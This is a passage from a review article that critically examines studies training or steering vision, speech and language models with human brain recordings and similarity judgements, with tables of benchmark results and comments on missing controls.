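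Zhao and colleagues also trained 15 personal models, each on one person's MEG responses to 100 pictures. Using 18 other pictures, they measured how much each pair of people differed in their MEG responses and how much the corresponding models differed. The two sets of differences correlated at 0.66, so the models had captured some of what distinguishes one person's brain activity from another's. Judgements averaged over many people can't capture such individual differences, though one person could make enough judgements to train a personal model. They did not test whether the personal models predict each person's choices.

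Training vision models on human similarity judgements can also improve their performance on ordinary tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Sundaram and colleagues in which models trained this way got better at counting objects, finding a particular object in other pictures, and separating objects from their background.

According to the same paper, simple ways of fitting a model to human judgements make it worse at other tasks. This is probably because judgements about very different objects contain little information about fine distinctions. A model that learns only that two dogs are much more alike than a dog and a teapot may lose the details that separate one breed from another. gLocal, a method Muttenthaler and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by changing how broad groups relate to one another while preserving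 the relations between similar pictures. Performance on other tasks stays the same or improves slightly.

The benefits also depend on what people were judging. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, later published in *Nature*), Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models mainly on similarities in meaning, then tested them on judgements about small image patches, which depend on visual detail. The effects were very small, though slightly positive for most models. The researchers expected little change because the training targeted the models' later layers, while the patch test used the early ones.

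Judgements are much easier to collect than brain recordings, and Zhao's group found that their method could work with judgements of as few as 100 pictures. But a network can come to match human judgements without training on either kind of data. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks to sort pictures into between 2 and 64 broad classes, which the researchers derived automatically from the internal activity of existing networks or from raw pixels. These networks matched human similarity judgements better than any others in the comparison. This fits the suggestion from Shao's group that coarse structure matters most. Future studies could use a network trained on broad classes like these, instead of on brain recordings, as an easy control.

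## Speech and language models trained on fMRI

Researchers have also used recordings of people reading or listening to stories, because photographs of objects can't be used to test whether brain recordings improve a model's handling of grammar or meaning. They have tuned text models such as BERT and speech models such as Wav2vec 2.0, mostly with around 100 million weights, which is very small by current standards. Many of the tuned models do slightly better on language tests, and for speech models it clearly matters that the recordings match the stimuli. It is much less certain that the improvement requires brain recordings, because text models can supply some of the same information.

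### BERT and a chapter of *Harry Potter*

Schwartz and colleagues gave BERT the 20 words a person had read in the 10 seconds before each fMRI image and trained it to predict the image. They trained only the readout for the first ten passes through the data, then trained BERT as well for the next 20. They tested the model on a part of the chapter left out of training. For each voxel, they checked whether the predictions for 20 images were closer to the real responses than to the responses for 20 other images, which would happen half the time by chance. The tuned BERT passed this test more often than the original BERT with its own readout, especially in language regions.

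The researchers tuned one copy of BERT on the participant with the most predictable brain activity, froze it, and fitted new readouts for the other participants. This copy predicted their responses better than the original BERT did, so some of what it had learned applied to other people. Training on MEG before fMRI slightly improved predictions for some participants, but made no difference or made them worse for others. The 146 passages where tuning changed the predictions most contained more verbs of movement and more commands than the other 1,022, although the researchers call this result preliminary.

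They used GLUE, a collection of English tests, to check how tuning affected BERT's language skills. They tested only two models, one trained on MEG and then fMRI and one trained on both together, and compared their scores with published scores for ordinary BERT. In *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models*, Negi, Oota and Deniz (2025) later ran ordinary English BERT on the same tests, and the last column gives the scores they got.

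| Test | Ordinary BERT, published scores | MEG, then fMRI | MEG and fMRI together | Ordinary BERT, later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 57.3 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 53.4 |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 93.0 | 93.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| How similar in meaning are two sentences? (STS-B) | 89.7 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 88.1 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.0 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
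| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 61.0 | 65.4 | 62.0 | 67.2 |

The largest gains from brain-tuning were 4.4 points on RTE and 2.7 on QNLI, but the later run of ordinary BERT beat both tuned models on RTE and came within 0.3 points of them on QNLI. The two runs of ordinary BERT differ by as much as 6.1 points, more than any change from brain-tuning. The groups may have used different versions of BERT or different settings, so it is risky to compare a tuned model with scores that someone else produced.

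Schwartz's group wrote that tuning may or may not help with these tests but clearly does no harm. That is slightly too favorable to the jointly trained model, which lost 1.4 points on film reviews and 1.1 on sentence similarity. The group trained no model on permuted recordings, so the GLUE scores can't show whether the content of the brain data had any effect.

### Brain-tuned speech models

Moussa and colleagues chose speech models because earlier work had found that these models predict activity in the brain's language regions mostly through low-level features of the sound. They wanted to know whether the models could learn something closer to meaning from fMRI.

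The researchers tuned Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, the half that processes sound before the other half writes the text. Each has about 90 million weights and 12 layers. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learned from sound alone, while Whisper learned from sound paired with transcripts. For each participant, they trained a linear readout and the model's 12 layers together to minimize squared error.

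After training on fMRI, Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT predicted responses to a new story in the late language regions about 30 percent better, relative to their original normalised scores. Whisper showed no significant gain there, and none of the models improved significantly in the primary auditory regions. Training on permuted recordings or on the activity of the larger Whisper Medium made alignment worse than in the original models, so the gain depended on pairing each stretch of sound with the right brain response.

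Brain-tuning also partly made up for a model's small size. In three participants, the tuned HuBERT predicted activity in the language regions almost as well as an untuned HuBERT with 320 million weights.

### How much of the match comes from sound

A speech model could predict a language region better just by following the sound more closely. To test this, Moussa's group removed sound features from the model's representation and measured how much alignment was left. They fitted a linear function that predicts the representation from one feature, subtracted its predictions from the representation, and fitted a new encoding model to the remainder. If *B*ₒ is the original alignment and *B*ᵣ the alignment of the remainder, the low-level impact is

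R = 100 × (Bₒ − Bᵣ) / Bₒ.

If alignment drops from 0.40 to 0.10, *R* is 75 percent. The researchers calculated *R* for the energy in 448 frequency bands, for pairs and triples of neighbouring speech sounds, and for 22 properties of how the mouth and vocal cords produce each sound. After brain-tuning, the average *R* was lower in the language regions for all three models but didn't change significantly in the auditory regions.

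*R* can fall even when a model relies on sound as much as before in absolute terms. Suppose sound features account for 0.30 of the alignment both before and after tuning, while the total rises from 0.40 to 0.52. *R* then falls from 75 to 58 percent because the added alignment comes from something else. This may be what happened in Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. But Whisper's total alignment hardly changed, so a lower *R* does mean that sound features account for less of it in absolute terms.

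The remainder still contains some traces of the sound along with meaning, because a linear function can't remove information that depends on a feature nonlinearly. The subtraction can also remove too much. For example, the word "dog" consists of three speech sounds, so removing triples of sounds also removes some information about which words the speaker used.

The researchers also compared distances between words inside the models. They paired each of about 2,000 words with words of similar meaning and words of similar sound, then subtracted the average distance to the similar-sounding words from the average distance to the similar-meaning words. The difference is positive in untuned speech models, where "divine", for example, lies closer to "divide" than to "god". After brain-tuning, the difference shrank in the late layers of Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, whereas in the untuned models it grew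 or stayed the same from layer to layer.

This suggests that meaning came to matter more relative to sound, but the difference between the two distances also depends on their overall scale. Halving distances of 0.8 and 0.3 would reduce the difference from 0.5 to 0.25, even though similar-sounding words would be just as close relative to words of similar meaning. A ratio of the two distances would avoid this problem.

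### Six tasks

A better match with language regions is useful to an engineer only if the model also performs better. Moussa and colleagues tested this with six tasks on speech that they hadn't used in brain-tuning. For five of them, they froze the model and trained a linear classifier on each layer. For the sixth, speech recognition, they trained the whole model further. They present the scores as charts, so the table gives only the direction of each change. The last column shows the results of training Wav2vec 2.0 on the activity of text models instead of brain recordings.

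| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of brain-tuning | Effect of text-model targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Transcribe spoken sentences | Better in Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT (Whisper not tested) | No clear gain |
| Sentence type | Tell apart three kinds of sentence in a speech collection | Better in all three models | Better |
| Sequence understanding | Choose which of 46 actions a spoken request calls for | Better in all three | No clear gain |
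| Speech sounds | Say which of 39 speech sounds occur in a clip | Better in all three | Better |
| Word identity | Say which of 35 words someone spoke | Better in all three | No clear gain |
| Emotion | Say which of six emotions an actor expressed | Slightly better in one, slightly worse in two | No clear gain |

The exception may arise because emotion in speech depends a lot on tone of voice, and the tuned models rely less on sound. They kept most of their ability to represent sound, though. When the researchers used the models' layers to reconstruct two standard descriptions of the sound spectrum, the early layers did as well as before tuning and the late ones only slightly worse.

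Most of these scores are averages over all 12 layers, which can be misleading because an engineer would use the best layer. If layer 6 already identifies words very well and layer 12 does badly, improving only layer 12 raises the average but doesn't help anyone who uses layer 6. Speech recognition is a better test in this respect because the researchers trained and scored the whole model.

Whisper improved most clearly, but its untuned encoder scored strangely low for a model built to transcribe speech, often close to chance or no better than always guessing the most common answer. The classifier probably failed to extract information that the encoder had. Brain-tuning may have made this information easier to extract, which is useful but isn't the same as improving the model's understanding of language.

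The gains shrank when the researchers used less brain data or tuned larger models on the same amount. They take this as a sign that more recordings would help. But it also raises doubts about whether the approach would much improve today's far larger speech models, which may already capture most of the information that a few hours of fMRI can add.

### Does it have to be a brain?

Continuing Wav2vec 2.0's ordinary training on the same stories left it about as good as before, so the extra audio doesn't explain the gains. Models tuned on permuted recordings generally did worse than untuned models, and the brain-tuned models did better than both.

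The activity of Whisper Medium was a stronger substitute for brain recordings. Models trained on it matched or outperformed the untuned ones, but brain-tuned models generally did better still, except at recognising emotion. The Whisper encoder's scores often stayed near chance when it was trained on these targets. The researchers used the same training procedure with the brain recordings, so the procedure alone can't explain why brain-tuning improved the encoder.

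The results with text models are the hardest to interpret. The researchers trained Wav2vec 2.0 to predict the activity of GPT-2 Medium or Llama 2 (7 billion weights) for the same stories. Both targets improved performance on sentence types and speech sounds, where brain-tuning had also produced its largest gains. Training on Llama 2 improved these two tasks slightly more than training on brain recordings did. Moussa and colleagues reason that text models represent meaning well, so tasks that improve with text-model targets must depend on meaning. On this view, brain-tuning produced its largest gains on tasks that rely heavily on meaning.

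However, neither task seems to need much understanding. A trained listener could write down the speech sounds of a language she doesn't know. The sentence types differ in their purpose in the collection. Some bring out dialect differences, some cover many combinations of sounds in few words, and the rest are more natural. By contrast, a model has to understand what the speaker wants in order to turn "Wake me up at eight o'clock" into an instruction to set an alarm. Text-model targets did not clearly help with that task.

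A simpler explanation is that the model learned to recognise words from both kinds of target. Llama 2's activity depends on the words in the transcript, so a speech model must recognise those words to predict it well. Recognising words also gives the model a lot of information about the speech sounds in them. The brain's language regions respond to words too, and much less directly to their sound, so training on fMRI could have had the same effect. Better word recognition would still be a real improvement, and it fits the lower reliance on sound features, but it is more modest than better semantic understanding.

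For these two tasks, targets from a text model can replace brain recordings. Producing them requires only a transcript, and Llama 2 did better than the older GPT-2, so a newer model might do better still. The best evidence that fMRI adds something comes from the other tasks, such as speech recognition and acting on requests, where brain-tuning helped but text-model targets didn't.

Even there, the comparison may understate how well the substitutes can work. The researchers joined the activity of many layers into one long target and had to train for 200 passes, longer than with the targets from Whisper Medium. A single well-chosen layer might be a better target. They also tried text models only with Wav2vec 2.0. Repeating the comparison with HuBERT and several choices of layer would require no new brain scans.

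### Readers of two languages

If a model learns about meaning from brain recordings, and not just about English words, the benefit should carry over to other languages. Bilingual people are a good source of data for testing this, because earlier studies found that their brains represent meaning similarly in both languages. Negi, Oota and Deniz used fMRI from six native Mandarin speakers who spoke English as a second language. Each person read the same 11 *Moth Radio Hour* stories in both languages, one word at a time.

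The researchers tuned an English BERT and a Chinese BERT on seven of the stories, with a separate model for each person and language. They used a contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each stretch of text to its brain response. They then tested the models on GLUE and on CLUE, a similar set of Chinese tests. They report that scores stayed level or improved on most tests, including those in the other language. The table lists ties and improvements separately, along with the average change in points, calculated from their scores.

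| Tuned model | Tests | Better | Equal | Worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | English | 9 | 0 | 1 | +0.56 |
| Chinese BERT | Chinese | 4 | 2 | 1 | +0.13 |
| Chinese BERT | English | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.00 |
| English BERT | Chinese | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.34 |

The gains within the same language are small, and across languages there is no gain on average. All four models, tuned and untuned, scored exactly 10.66 on a Chinese idiom test, which suggests that none of them learned the task, so that tie means very little. The models' predictions of brain activity didn't improve either, so it's hard to attribute any change in the language scores to a closer match with the brain.

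The group's full paper, *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025), reports stronger results and adds models that were already multilingual. This time the tuned models also predicted brain activity better than the untuned ones in about 70 percent of the voxels that respond to meaning.

When the researchers tested models in the language of the recordings, single-language models improved on seven of nine English tests and six of seven Chinese tests. Multilingual models improved on eight of the English tests and all seven Chinese tests. When the researchers tested models in the other language, the counts were at least as high, and the multilingual models improved on all 16 tests. The researchers also report improvement in two of three comparisons covering German, French and Spanish.

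Counts like these don't show how large the improvements were. Chinese BERT could do as well or better on seven of ten English tests and still have an average gain of zero. The models also improved on as many tests in the other language as in the one they trained on. They may have learned something about meaning that the two languages share, but the extra training could also have changed them in a general way that helps with any test. Training on permuted recordings could distinguish between these explanations.

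Negi and colleagues attribute the transfer specifically to bilingual brains, because recordings from bilingual people gave better results than recordings from monolingual people in six of seven comparisons. But the two groups may also differ in how well they paid attention, how still they lay in the scanner, and how reliable their responses were. With so few participants, such differences could easily affect the result. A stronger test would match the groups on noise ceiling and amount of data.

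### Training a model away from the brain

These experiments all try to make models more like the brain and look for an improvement. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, instead trained language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict words, then checked whether other language skills got worse. If those skills did, the information that predicts brain activity might be important for language.

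The method is called gradient reversal. The researchers add a readout that learns to predict the brain recordings as usual. When the training signal passes from the readout back into the model, they flip its sign. The readout therefore keeps looking for information about the brain, while the model changes in whatever way makes the readout's predictions worse. At the same time, the model continues its ordinary training on the words of the story. The total loss is

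L = 0.1 × L_lm + 10 × L_ba.

*L*_lm is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and *L*_ba is the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and recorded responses, averaged over voxels. If θ stands for the model's weights and η for the size of a training step, the reversal changes the usual update to

θ ← θ − η (0.1 × ∂L_lm/∂θ − 10 × ∂L_ba/∂θ).

Without the reversal, the second minus sign would be a plus. The correlation is squared because strong negative and strong positive correlations are equally informative. A readout can turn one into the other by flipping the sign of its weights. With the square, the model can hide the information only by bringing the correlation close to zero.

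In the earlier example of the wolf, the dog and the teapot, one unit gave the values 1, 2 and 3, a voxel responded with 0, 0 and 3, and an ordinary training step changed the unit's values to 1.15, 1.7 and 3.15. A reversed step instead changes them to 0.85, 2.3 and 2.85. The correlation between unit and voxel falls from 0.87 to 0.71, so even the best new linear readout would predict the voxel less well. Over many steps, as the readout adapts each time, the model loses more and more of the information that a linear readout can use.

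Merlin and Toneva applied this to BERT, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, using LoRA. They used two sets of fMRI recordings, one from eight people reading the *Harry Potter* chapter and one from six people reading 11 *Moth* stories. The readout predicted only voxels in language regions.

To account for any damage from the extra training or from gradient reversal itself, they also trained control models in the same way but with the fMRI images in a permuted order. These models kept their alignment with the brain.

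The researchers compared a brain-misaligned model with its control only if the two did not differ significantly in word prediction and the misaligned one was significantly worse at predicting brain activity. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models for six of the eight participants met both conditions. This selection makes sense because the effects of losing alignment can't be studied in a model that never lost it. However, with so little text, the misaligned model could be slightly worse at word prediction without the statistical test detecting it, and that difference could still affect the other tests.

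### More than 200 language tests

For the comparison, Merlin and Toneva used the Holmes benchmark, which has more than 200 datasets on grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. In each test, a small classifier receives the model's internal activity for a piece of text and learns to predict a label, such as whether a word is a noun or whether "The keys on the table is missing" is grammatical. The classifier's accuracy shows how much of this information it can extract from the model's activity.

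Each classifier was trained six times with different random starts. A model won on a dataset only if its scores were significantly higher than the other model's. The final result is a win rate, which measures only how often one model beat the other, so a half-point difference counts the same as a ten-point one if it is consistent across the six starts.

They also trained brain-tuned models, which used the recordings without gradient reversal. The table shows the overall results for each model and set of recordings. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

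| Model and recordings | Control against brain-misaligned model | Brain-tuned against pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | Control better (p < 0.001) | No significant overall gain reported |
| BERT, *Moth* | Control better (p < 0.01) | Brain-tuned better (p < 0.05) |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | Control ahead, but not significantly (p = 0.055) | No significant overall gain reported |
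| GPT-2, *Moth* | Inconsistent | Brain-tuned better (p < 0.001) |
| Llama 3.2, *Harry Potter* | Control better (p < 0.001) | Brain-tuned better (p < 0.001) |
| Llama 3.2, *Moth* | Control better (p < 0.001) | Brain-tuned better (p < 0.01) |

Averaged over all six combinations, the control models did significantly better than the misaligned ones. The controls also did better in each of the five areas of language, but none of those average differences was significant. The areas with significant differences varied by combination. With BERT and *Harry Potter*, the misaligned models did significantly worse in all five areas. With Llama 3.2, they did significantly worse in grammar and meaning after training on *Harry Potter*, but in grammar and word forms after training on *Moth*. The claim that losing brain alignment affects meaning and grammar most is therefore less well supported than the overall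 result.

GPT-2 with the *Moth* recordings is a weak test, because the reversal significantly reduced alignment for only three participants. The researchers plausibly attribute the inconsistent language results to this. This combination therefore neither supports nor contradicts their conclusion.

The brain-tuned models beat the controls in all six combinations (p < 0.001 each). On average, they were significantly better in grammar and meaning. One individual topic with a clear gain was the placement of words like "ever", which can appear in "nobody has ever complained" but not in "somebody has ever complained".

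The comparison isn't well matched, so it supports brain-tuning less strongly than it seems to. Only the control models went through gradient reversal, and some of the difference may come from damage this did to them. The results for GPT-2 and *Harry Potter* give a reason to suspect this, because brain-tuning significantly raised alignment above the control's for only two participants, yet the tuned models were clearly better on the language tests. A fairer control would use permuted recordings and no gradient reversal.

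The comparison with the unmodified pretrained model avoids that problem, but its results are weaker. In some settings the pretrained model still did better. With BERT and *Harry Potter*, the brain-tuned model had a higher win rate only for word forms, and the difference wasn't significant. Where the brain-tuned models did better, they had also received extra language training on the stories, so the gains may not come entirely from the brain data.

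### Is brain alignment necessary for language skills?

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for a language model to keep its linguistic competence. Their results show at least that some of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for language, since the misaligned models did worse on many tests of grammar and meaning. If the models had predicted brain activity only through something trivial, such as how many words a person read during each fMRI image, removing that information would probably have had little effect on these tests.

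But that doesn't mean that brain alignment causes the language skills. Suppose a language region responds more strongly to passages about people than to passages about objects. A model that represents this distinction will predict the region's activity, and a classifier can use the model's representations to tell whether the subject of a sentence is alive. Gradient reversal removes the distinction because the distinction predicts brain activity. The classifier then fails because the model has lost information about language that happened to be visible in the scan. It would have failed in the same way if the researchers had removed the distinction using human-written labels.

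Brain activity during reading reflects many such properties, including the topic, the grammar and how familiar the words are. The reversal can't remove "brain information" without also removing information about these properties. A model that used the same kinds of information for its language tasks but was never trained on brain recordings would also show brain alignment, and removing that alignment would damage it just as much.

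The permuted control doesn't solve this problem. Permuted recordings have no consistent relation to the text, so the readout finds mostly chance correlations, and the reversed signal has no stable feature to remove. With correctly paired recordings, the readout finds real information about the text, and the reversal removes it. The two models therefore differ both in whether they lost brain-related information and in how much useful information they lost overall. The control shows that gradient reversal alone isn't responsible for the poorer results, but it can't show that brain-related information matters more than other useful information.

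Computational lesions, in which researchers set small groups of a model's weights to zero, also suggest in other models that the two kinds of information are hard to separate. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) tested six multilingual models against fMRI from 112 people who listened to about 100 minutes of a story in English, Chinese or French. Disabling a compact group of weights that matters across languages reduced the correlation with brain activity by 60 percent. Disabling weights that matter mainly for one language weakened predictions especially for native speakers of that language. The researchers chose the weights for their importance to the models' language processing, not for their relation to the brain. The drop in brain alignment is what one would expect if alignment largely follows from representing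 language well.

Merlin and Toneva's own models also count, in a sense, against necessity. The misaligned models predicted words, the task language models are trained on, about as well as the controls did. They lost information that a classifier could read from their internal activity. The researchers measured brain alignment in the last layer, so similar information may have survived in earlier layers, where the model could still use it. To show a loss of competence in practice, they would also need to test what the models write or which sentences they assign higher probability to.

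A better control would remove real information from the model using artificial responses that don't come from a brain. Researchers could make these responses by randomly mixing the original model's own activity and adding noise until the mixtures are exactly as predictable from the text as the fMRI responses. They could then train one model away from the recordings and another away from the artificial responses, and check that both lose the same amount of predictive information. If both do equally badly on the language tests, the recordings were just one way of removing useful information. If the brain-misaligned model does worse, the recordings must pick out information that matters more for language than an arbitrary sample of the information in the model.

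## Recordings of reasoning, social perception and moral judgement

Recordings of people listening to a story in a scanner may contain little about the abilities that matter most for how an AI system behaves, because listeners don't have to solve a problem or decide whether someone acted wrongly. Some researchers instead record people while they reason, judge an action or watch others interact, hoping that a model trained on those recordings will get better at the same task.

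Neuroscience gives reason to expect that story recordings aren't enough. The brain's language network responds very selectively to language. A separate set of regions, the multiple-demand network, is active during many kinds of difficult task, including maths and unfamiliar problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) also cites evidence from patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, that logical reasoning doesn't depend on natural language.

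Language models may have a similar division. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning. Tasks that rely on the same brain network in people used many of the same artificial neurons in the models, while tasks that rely on different networks had little overlap. If models are divided this way, training one on recordings from the brain's language regions might leave much of its reasoning unchanged.

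### Moral judgement

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used fMRI recordings that Koster-Hale and colleagues published in 2013. The participants read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral actions, then rated each action on a four-point scale. Some of the wrongs were intentional and others accidental. Karpov's team used a version of the data with one value for each of 1,024 areas across the brain.

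The researchers fine-tuned four text models from the BERT family, with 108 million to 864 million weights. They added one layer that predicted the brain response to a scenario and another that classified the behaviour in a short text as wrong or not wrong, using the commonsense part of the ETHICS benchmark. They trained some models on ETHICS alone, some on ETHICS and the brain recordings together, and some on one after the other. The table shows the correlation between predicted and recorded brain responses, averaged over each model's layers.

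| Training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-v2-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.217 | 0.173 | 0.271 |
| ETHICS only | Not reported | 0.145 | 0.266 |
| ETHICS and fMRI together | 0.213 | 0.156 | 0.273 |
| ETHICS, then fMRI | Not reported | 0.144 | 0.264 |
| fMRI, then ETHICS | Not reported | Not reported | 0.237 |

None of these orders significantly improved the match with the brain. The standard deviations are about 0.1, far larger than any of the differences.

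Accuracy on ETHICS didn't improve consistently either. Adding the recordings to training on ETHICS raised average accuracy from 59.2 to 62.0 percent for BERT-large and from 79.0 to 80.6 percent for RoBERTa, but lowered it from 58.3 to 57.0 percent for the smaller BERT and from 64.1 to 52.9 percent for DeBERTa. These averages are a poor basis for comparison because they cover unequal numbers of runs (nine with recordings and three without for DeBERTa) and many runs scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

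The training didn't make the models more brain-aligned, so the experiment can't show whether a model with more human-like responses to moral scenarios would judge them better.

Karpov and colleagues' models predicted activity in regions linked to morality no better than in visual regions, which were included as a control. Since the participants read the scenarios, a model might predict visual activity from something as simple as the amount of text. The researchers also trained on all 1,024 areas, most of which have no special role in moral judgement, and they suggest that selecting regions might give a clearer signal. They conclude that the approach needs larger datasets and more effective fine-tuning, and they don't see their result as strong evidence that it can't work.

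### A sitcom and a social brain region

In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) trained on recordings from a single brain region, the superior temporal sulcus (STS). This groove along the side of the brain responds to social interaction and helps people interpret what others intend and feel. The recordings came from six people who watched the sitcom *Friends* for the CNeuroMod project.

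The researchers tuned TVLT, a model with about 90 million weights that processes video and sound together. For each brain image, the model received the preceding 12 seconds of the show and learned to predict the response in the STS by minimising squared error. They trained a separate model for each person on the first three seasons, about 28 hours of recordings.

Even with this much data, few voxels gave a reliable signal. The researchers kept only voxels whose activity they could predict from other viewers' brains. They wanted to use the threshold of 0.4 from earlier brain-tuning work, but any threshold above 0.25 left some people with no STS voxels. At 0.25, each person had between 100 and 700. This filter also favours responses that everyone shares, so if two viewers interpret a scene differently, the difference in their brain activity counts as noise.

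On the fourth season, the tuned models predicted activity in the STS and one of two neighbouring regions significantly better than the original model did. A control model that continued its ordinary training on the same episodes showed no significant change, so exposure to *Friends* doesn't explain the improvement.

The tuned models also got better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips, even when the researchers removed all clips from *Friends*. The models did not improve overall at recognising sentiment and emotion in YouTube videos of people talking to the camera. F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose significantly for only one of the six emotions, sadness, and accuracy on sadness fell.

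Policzer and colleagues conclude that the benefit extends only to situations similar to the training material. But the models may have learned about sitcoms rather than people. For example, audience laughter could help a model find sarcastic lines without understanding them, and training on brain responses could have made the model more sensitive to laughter. Removing the laughter from the test clips would show whether the benefit depends on it.

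The statistical evidence is also limited because the researchers compared six brain-tuned models with a single copy of each control. If that copy happened to score badly, all six comparisons would look better. The researchers didn't train models on permuted recordings or on another brain region, so although the result supports brain-tuning over ordinary training on *Friends*, it doesn't show that the STS signal has to come from the matching scene or that a social region works better than any other.

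### Steering a model towards the right answer

Logic problems avoid one difficulty of moral and social tasks because each has a correct answer. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) used fMRI recordings of ten adults who each solved 70 such problems. Some premises assigned things to classes (all blons are pink, and Ken is a blon), and others put people in order (Ned is slower than Max, and Max is slower than Sam). The participants judged whether a conclusion followed. The made-up words kept them from relying on what they already knew.

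Ten language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights answered the same problems with "True" or "False". They got between 71.4 and 97.1 percent right, while the people averaged 86.4 percent.

Before changing the models, the researchers measured how well the models matched the brain's reasoning regions. The normalised score was about 0.76 across all problems but only 0.27 within each type of problem. Much of the higher score arose because both the models and the brains distinguished the two types. The researchers describe these scores as shares of the explainable variance, but they are normalised correlations, which must be squared to give the shares, about 58 and 7 percent.

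They then used the recordings to steer the models. Steering changes a model's internal activity while it answers a question, but leaves its weights as they were. It works as follows:

1. Fit a linear readout for each person, layer and problem type.
2. Choose a problem that the model got wrong and the person got right. Calculate which change in the model's activity would bring its predicted brain response closer to the person's recorded one.
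3. Shift the activity in that direction, up to a fixed distance from where it started. Do this throughout the middle half of the layers.
4. After every five steps, let the model answer again, and stop as soon as it is correct.

Suppose a readout predicts a voxel's response as 2r₁ − r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are two of the model's numbers. If both are 1, the prediction is 1. If the person's recorded response is 3, this is too low, so the method raises r₁ and lowers r₂ by half as much. Changing them to 1.4 and 0.8 raises the prediction to 2.

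However, the method does more than make the model's activity resemble a brain's. The researchers left out the readout's constant *b* when they calculated the direction. With squared error, this omission adds a push of Wᵀb, which is the same for every problem of one type. Steering worked better with this push than without it, but the push alone had almost no effect.

### How to read a 100 percent success rate

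In six models, the researchers could correct every wrong answer with at least one person's recording. This result is weaker than it sounds because there are only two possible answers, so any shift that changes a wrong answer makes it right. The search stops as soon as that happens, and it can check the answer up to 40 times per person, with as many as ten people per problem. Any one person's recordings corrected between 52 and 86 percent of the answers.

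The same procedure also made some correct answers wrong, an average of 37.6 percent of them with the largest shifts. This is lower than the rate at which it corrected wrong answers, which suggests that the recordings shift the models towards correct answers to some extent. But the models may also have been less certain about the problems they got wrong, which would make those answers easier to change in any direction.

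Random data corrected fewer answers than the recordings did, especially when the researchers allowed only small shifts. Recordings from the language and multiple-demand regions also worked less well than those from the reasoning regions. These comparisons are better evidence that the brain data contributed something than the 100 percent figure is.

To be useful in practice, steering must work when nobody knows the answer. Xiao and colleagues tested this by averaging the successful shifts and adding the result to the models' activity on new problems. Accuracy improved in four of the six models, while random directions didn't help. The researchers had to find a suitable strength for each model, and adding too strong a shift usually lowered accuracy.

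The average shift might work by correcting a simple bias. If a model answers "False" too often, most of its mistakes will be on true conclusions, and the average shift will push it towards "True". That would raise its accuracy on new problems without improving its logic. Separate scores for true and false conclusions would help test this, but the researchers combined the two in their breakdown of the results.

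### Training the weights

Steering has to be repeated for every question, so the researchers also tried to make the change permanent by training the models' weights. They first trained each model to produce, without steering, the shifted activity that had led to right answers, while keeping its activity the same on problems it had already solved. The trained models did better on new problems, including longer ones, and most also improved on a third kind of logic problem. But because the researchers had kept only the shifts that led to right answers, this training used the answer key as well as the recordings.

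The second version is closer to ordinary brain-tuning with a task loss:

L = L_answer − λ × similarity.

The first term trains the model to give the correct answer. The second rewards activity whose predicted brain response resembles the recordings. It applies only to problems the model originally got wrong and uses only recordings from people who got them right. The comparison models were trained on the correct answers alone, so this is a fairer test of what the recordings add.

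Across ten models, adding the recordings raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 2.2 percentage points, with gains ranging from 0.5 to 6.4. The paper's headline figure of 13 points comes from one model, Mistral-7B, on the third kind of logic problem. It is the difference between the best of five runs with recordings (83.7 percent) and the best of five without (70.5 percent), so it is a poor guide to the typical benefit.

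Training the model's internal activity to match random data also beat training on the answers alone, but the gain was smaller than with the recordings. Using the correct answers as the target for that activity worked no better than random data. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the extra loss term, whatever its target, and the brain data seem to add more.

The researchers describe no control with permuted recordings, which would be a stricter test than random data. Another useful control would use a stronger language model's internal activity as the training target. Llama 3.3, one of the ten models, solved 97.1 percent of the original problems, so its activity might guide a weaker model at least as well as brain recordings do.

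The gain also didn't depend on better brain alignment, since the standard alignment score didn't consistently rise or fall after training. Xiao and colleagues point out that people make mistakes too, so a more accurate model won't necessarily match them better overall. Their result suggests that recordings can be a useful source of training targets, but not that a more brain-like model reasons better.

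The improvement also did not extend to reasoning in general. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, models trained with the recordings scored the same on average as those trained on the answers alone. Programs can also generate unlimited logic problems with correct answers, so the cost of scanner data is hard to justify. The recordings still helped when the researchers gave Mistral-7B up to 192 extra problems of this kind, but the researchers tested this with only one model and one random start.

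The effect also appeared in a second dataset, from the Human Connectome Project, so it is less likely to depend on one experiment. The people recorded were comparing pairs of patterned shapes, which the researchers described to the models in words. Steering corrected about 80 percent of the models' wrong answers. In five models, training on the recordings and answers together again worked better than training on the answers alone.

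### Few trials and mixed signals

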